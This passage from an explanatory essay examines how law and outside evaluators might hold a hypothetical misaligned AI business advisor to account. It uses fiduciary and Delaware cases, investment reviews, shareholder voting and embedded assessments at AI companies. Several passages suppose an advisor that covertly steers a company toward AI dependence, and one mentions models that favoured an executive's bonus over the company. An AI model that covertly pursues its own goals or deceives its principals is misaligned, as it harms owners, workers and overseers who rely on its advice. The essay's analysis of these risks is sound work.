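Some people noticed traces. In the 1970s, one of the company's engineers suspected the truth and fixed weaknesses in machines in Syria. The company fired him after American eavesdroppers complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying. He knew nothing of the secret, but after his release he talked publicly about his suspicions. *The Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 on the company's links to American intelligence.

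Several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts after the suspicions became public. Others kept buying, and Iran soon resumed its purchases. Customers had seen accusations, which the company denied, and changing a government's encryption system is expensive and risky. The German agency sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

The parallel with an AI advisor is limited. Crypto AG's owners knew what the company was for and deceived its customers, whereas a misaligned advisor would steer a company without its owners' knowledge. Crypto AG also had no outside shareholders who could have sold their shares in protest. Its machines had a defect that a skilled engineer could find and repair, while the parcel company's plan B might contain no defect or false statement.

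The case does show that a company can profitably serve a hidden purpose for decades, and that published suspicions may not drive its customers away. An AI advisor's goal could in some ways be even harder to establish. Miller's account drew on internal histories of the operation, written by or for people who had taken part in it. If an advisor's goal arose by accident in training, no such history would exist to leak, and no insider would know about the goal.

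## Who, apart from the market, asks whose ends a strategy serves?

With plan B, which hands route planning to an AI system, the parcel company earns 8 million euros a year more than it would have without the advisor, so its shareholders would struggle to show that anyone had harmed them. But some laws concern loyalty or control, and these apply even when nobody has lost money.

### Advisers who made everyone richer and still had to pay

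A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person, the principal, with single-minded loyalty. Company directors and trustees are fiduciaries. In English law, a fiduciary who makes a profit from the position must hand it over unless the principal gave informed consent to their keeping it.

The rule goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease on a market's profits for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took a new one for himself. The court made him account to the child for it, even though the child could never have had it. The judge feared that if trustees could keep such leases, few would ever renew them for the people they served.

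The most famous modern case is the House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), usually cited as *Boardman v Phipps* (1967). Tom Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a badly run textile company. He and one of the beneficiaries used their own money to buy most of the other shares, then reorganised the company and sold some of its assets. The trust gained about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. They had acted honestly, and the trustees had been unwilling to buy the shares, but the judges ruled by three to two that the men had to hand over their profit, less a generous payment for their work, because they had used knowledge and opportunities that came from acting for the trust.

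The UK Supreme Court declined to relax the rule in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). After a wealthy Georgian businessman died in 2008, two related firms worked on a lucrative deal to recover his scattered assets for his family. Three men in senior roles at the firms resigned and took the business for themselves. The trial judge put their profit at $179 million and let them keep 25% for their work and skill, so they owed about $134 million.

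The men argued that a court should first ask whether they could have made the same profit without breaching their duty. All seven judges dismissed the appeal, but for different reasons. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, said the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that a defence based on what might have happened would weaken the deterrent. Lord Leggatt thought the law already required the breach to have caused the profit, and that it had done so in this case.

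This approach avoids the main difficulty with plan B, which is that nobody can show the better plan A existed. To claim lost profit, the parcel company would have to prove what a loyal advisor would have found. If it claimed the fiduciary's gain instead, it would need to prove only that the fiduciary profited from the position without its consent. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that what the principal would otherwise have earned is irrelevant to such a claim.

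However, the remedy works only on gains that a court can transfer. If an advisor's goal is for companies to depend on AI, achieving that goal produces no money to transfer.

### In Delaware, a fair price can save a conflicted deal

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Its courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith, and in the honest belief that their decision would benefit the company. If the directors had no personal stake in the decision, a court will rarely reconsider it. A board that compared plan B with the company's own plan and chose B would be well protected.

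A conflict of interest can trigger a much stricter standard called entire fairness. Those who made the deal must then normally show that the process and the price were fair to the company. The process includes who proposed the deal, how the two sides negotiated and what the board knew.

Tesla shareholders invoked the entire-fairness standard to challenge the company's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company. According to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla's 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity* (2023), the price was $2.6 billion, and Elon Musk owned about 22% of each company and sat on both boards. The shareholders sought $13 billion from him, arguing that he had made Tesla overpay for an insolvent company. The trial judge assumed that Musk controlled Tesla, applied the standard and still found the deal fair. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder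 Litigation* (2023) affirmed that result. The court treated process and price as parts of one test, but Mondaq's *Entire Fairness* notes that the court called price the paramount consideration.

Suppose the parcel company's main owner also owned the supplier of the AI planner. A Delaware court would ask whose ends the deal served. But if the supplier charged a normal price and the parcel company's profits rose, the owner would have a good defence, and that financial evidence could settle the case.

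The contrast with England has limits. Delaware courts also make disloyal fiduciaries give up secret profits. They have not required proof of harm to the company since *Guth v. Loft* (1939), in which the president of a sweets company had taken the Pepsi-Cola business for himself. English law allows conflicts of interest if the company has properly agreed to them.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed its review of deals with controlling owners. Approval by either a committee of independent directors or a vote of uninvolved shareholders can now protect most of these deals, provided those approving know the important facts. A deal that takes the company private needs both for protection. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the power to elect most of the board can count as a controlling owner only with real power over management and at least a third of the votes, so Musk, with 22%,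 would not qualify.

### Who would answer for a misaligned advisor?

None of these cases applies directly to an AI advisor. An AI system is not a legal person, so it owes no duties, and nobody can sue it. A plaintiff would have to sue the vendor that supplied it, the executive who relied on it or the board that approved the plan.

| Responsible party | Who can complain | What they must prove | Remedy if shareholders lost nothing |
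|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The client company | A broken promise, a misleading statement, or a duty of loyalty and an unauthorised gain | Sometimes cancelling the contract; handing over the gain if the vendor owed loyalty |
| Executive | The company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf | A personal interest, bad faith or serious carelessness | Handing over any personal gain; dismissal |
| Board | The company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf | Bad faith, such as knowingly ignoring its duty to monitor the company | Little, beyond replacing the directors |

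The vendor looks like the best target for a claim, because it may have made a profit. Suppose it advises the parcel company, also sells it the AI planner, and earns a profit of 1.5 million euros a year from the planner. If the vendor were a fiduciary and had concealed its interest, an English court could order it to hand over that profit. If the court let the vendor keep 25%, as in the Georgian case, the company would receive 1.125 million euros for each year of the contract, even though plan B had made the company richer.

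But a company that sells software does not normally undertake to put its customers' interests first. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders were not the customers' fiduciaries. The dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars, and the customers' trust did not change that. A court could easily view an AI vendor the same way unless the vendor had promised loyal advice in its contract. And if the advisor acquired its goal by accident in training, the vendor may have earned nothing beyond the agreed fee.

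An executive who relied on the advisor in good faith was misled rather than disloyal. Her chat logs could help prove a private motive if she had one, but otherwise they would mostly support her defence. The English Companies Act 2006 also requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a director who approved whatever the advisor proposed might breach that duty. Even then, the company would struggle to show that the breach had cost it money.

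Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute refers to an expert "person", so it is debatable whether a chatbot qualifies. A shareholder who accuses the board of failing to supervise the use of AI must show something close to deliberate neglect.

The planners who lost their jobs could not bring any of these claims for disloyalty, because directors owe loyalty to the company. They would have to rely on employment law, as neighbours harmed by a leak would rely on environmental law or a claim for damages. These other claims depend on what the company did, regardless of who suggested it.

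### Blocking a profitable deal because of who gains control

Governments can object to a change of control even when every shareholder benefits. In the United States, a committee of government departments reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security, and the president can block a purchase.

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share, 40% above the market price. U.S. Steel's shareholders voted overwhelmingly in favour. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025 on national security grounds, and President Trump allowed it that June on conditions. One condition gave the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A fair price could not have met the government's objection, and the eventual remedy gave it a say in the company's decisions.

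The American definition of control is broad enough to cover some kinds of influence. It includes the power to decide important matters through ownership, board seats, contracts or other means, whether or not anyone uses that power. But the review also requires a transaction with a foreign person, and a chief executive who consults a chatbot is not selling a stake in the company.

Regulators of technology suppliers come closer to asking this question. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The department was concerned that the Russian government could use its power over the company to exploit the software's access to American computers. It did not need to show that the software worked badly or had already harmed its users.

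A government could ban an AI advisor from a hostile country on similar grounds, without proving that any particular advice was slanted. But only the government can start such a case. Because the test concerns who has power over the vendor, an advisor from a trusted domestic vendor would pass, whatever goals it had picked up in training.

### Letting shareholders vote on more than profit

Investors look for profit when they trade shares, but many care about other things too. Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that companies should pursue what their shareholders want, including their ethical aims, and should learn what that is by letting shareholders vote on policy.

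Hart and Zingales argue that the usual reply, that a company should earn as much as it can and let shareholders give to charity, works only when individuals can undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. In their example, a retailer sells high-capacity gun magazines, and shareholders who worry about mass shootings might achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to gun control. AI dependence may be similar, because once the parcel company's planners have left, no shareholder can use a larger dividend to restore the company's ability to run without AI.

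A vote brings out these concerns in a way that trading does not. Suppose a plan adds 1 million euros to profit but costs the depots' neighbours 3 million. A shareholder with 0.01% of the company would gain 100 euros. If her vote decided the matter, she could spare the neighbours that loss by giving up her 100 euros, which even a slightly public-spirited person might do.

Now suppose a bidder who intends to adopt the plan offers to buy everyone's shares at a higher price. A shareholder with only a few shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she may as well take the money. If most shareholders reason this way, the plan goes ahead even though most would have voted against it. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". Market discipline can therefore push a company away from what its shareholders want, because a takeover can remove managers who were respecting their wishes.

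Shareholders already vote on companies' use of AI. In 2024, more than a third of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a request for a report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Most such votes in the United States are advisory, and companies have long been able to exclude proposals about ordinary business, which might include route planning. Shareholders in many British companies can give directors binding instructions, but usually need 75% of the votes.

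For the parcel company, the more serious limit is shareholders' lack of information. They could vote to keep enough planners to run the network by hand, which would block plan B without anyone having to prove that the advisor was disloyal, but they could not vote for plan A because nobody has told them about it.

### Could the law require an AI advisor to be loyal?

Some lawyers and researchers want to extend duties of loyalty to AI. In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that it puts its users' interests first and minimises and discloses conflicts of interest. They want designers to treat loyalty as a goal alongside privacy and fairness. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) propose a procedure for building and auditing such systems. The designer first identifies the principals, then works out their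 interests, and only then can test whether the system serves those interests.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers should design agents to obey the law. These duties could include loyalty, but a court would still need a person or company from which to collect any money.

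In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used predictive technology to guide investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just tell the investor about it. Critics objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

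*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) argues that making online platforms owe loyalty to their users would conflict with the loyalty their directors already owe to the company and its shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users. An AI vendor that earns more when its clients depend on AI would face the same conflict. Supporters of the proposal can reply that law firms and asset managers also profit while owing duties to their clients, but those firms have a narrower business and long-established professional rules.

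A duty of loyalty would also have to be owed to the company rather than to the user. An advisor perfectly loyal to its user might help a chief executive protect her bonus at the company's expense, much as several models did in So and Imas's experiments. Even a duty to the company would not protect outsiders.

A breach of any such duty would still be hard to prove. English fiduciary law deals with this problem by keeping fiduciaries out of situations that would tempt them, so that courts need not determine their motives. A legislature could do the same with vendors, for example by banning a company that sells strategic advice from taking commissions on the software its advisor recommends. This would remove a known temptation, but it would not help with a goal the advisor acquired by accident, because nobody could say in advance which situations would lead the advisor to act on it.

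### Outside assessors inside the AI companies

Outside evaluators can also examine the advisor before any client relies on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

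Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR gave its main conclusions freely but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the removals, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter on 4 December that the company could not share the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

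Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its examiner, because the examiner's authority comes from the law.

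OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved four outside organisations, followed on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for the other two.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
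|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest round of training by reward, and possibly its monitoring systems later | The first phase covers a single training run |
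| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

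The terms do include some protection against a whitewash. Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

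Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to the parcel company. A model that covertly worked against its developer would be a poor choice of advisor, and an assessor with access to training records might find evidence that no client could obtain. But none of the four published plans mentions testing whether a model slants business advice. Apollo's assessment would also miss a goal that the developer had added on purpose, such as steering clients towards the developer's products, because the model would be doing what its developer wanted.
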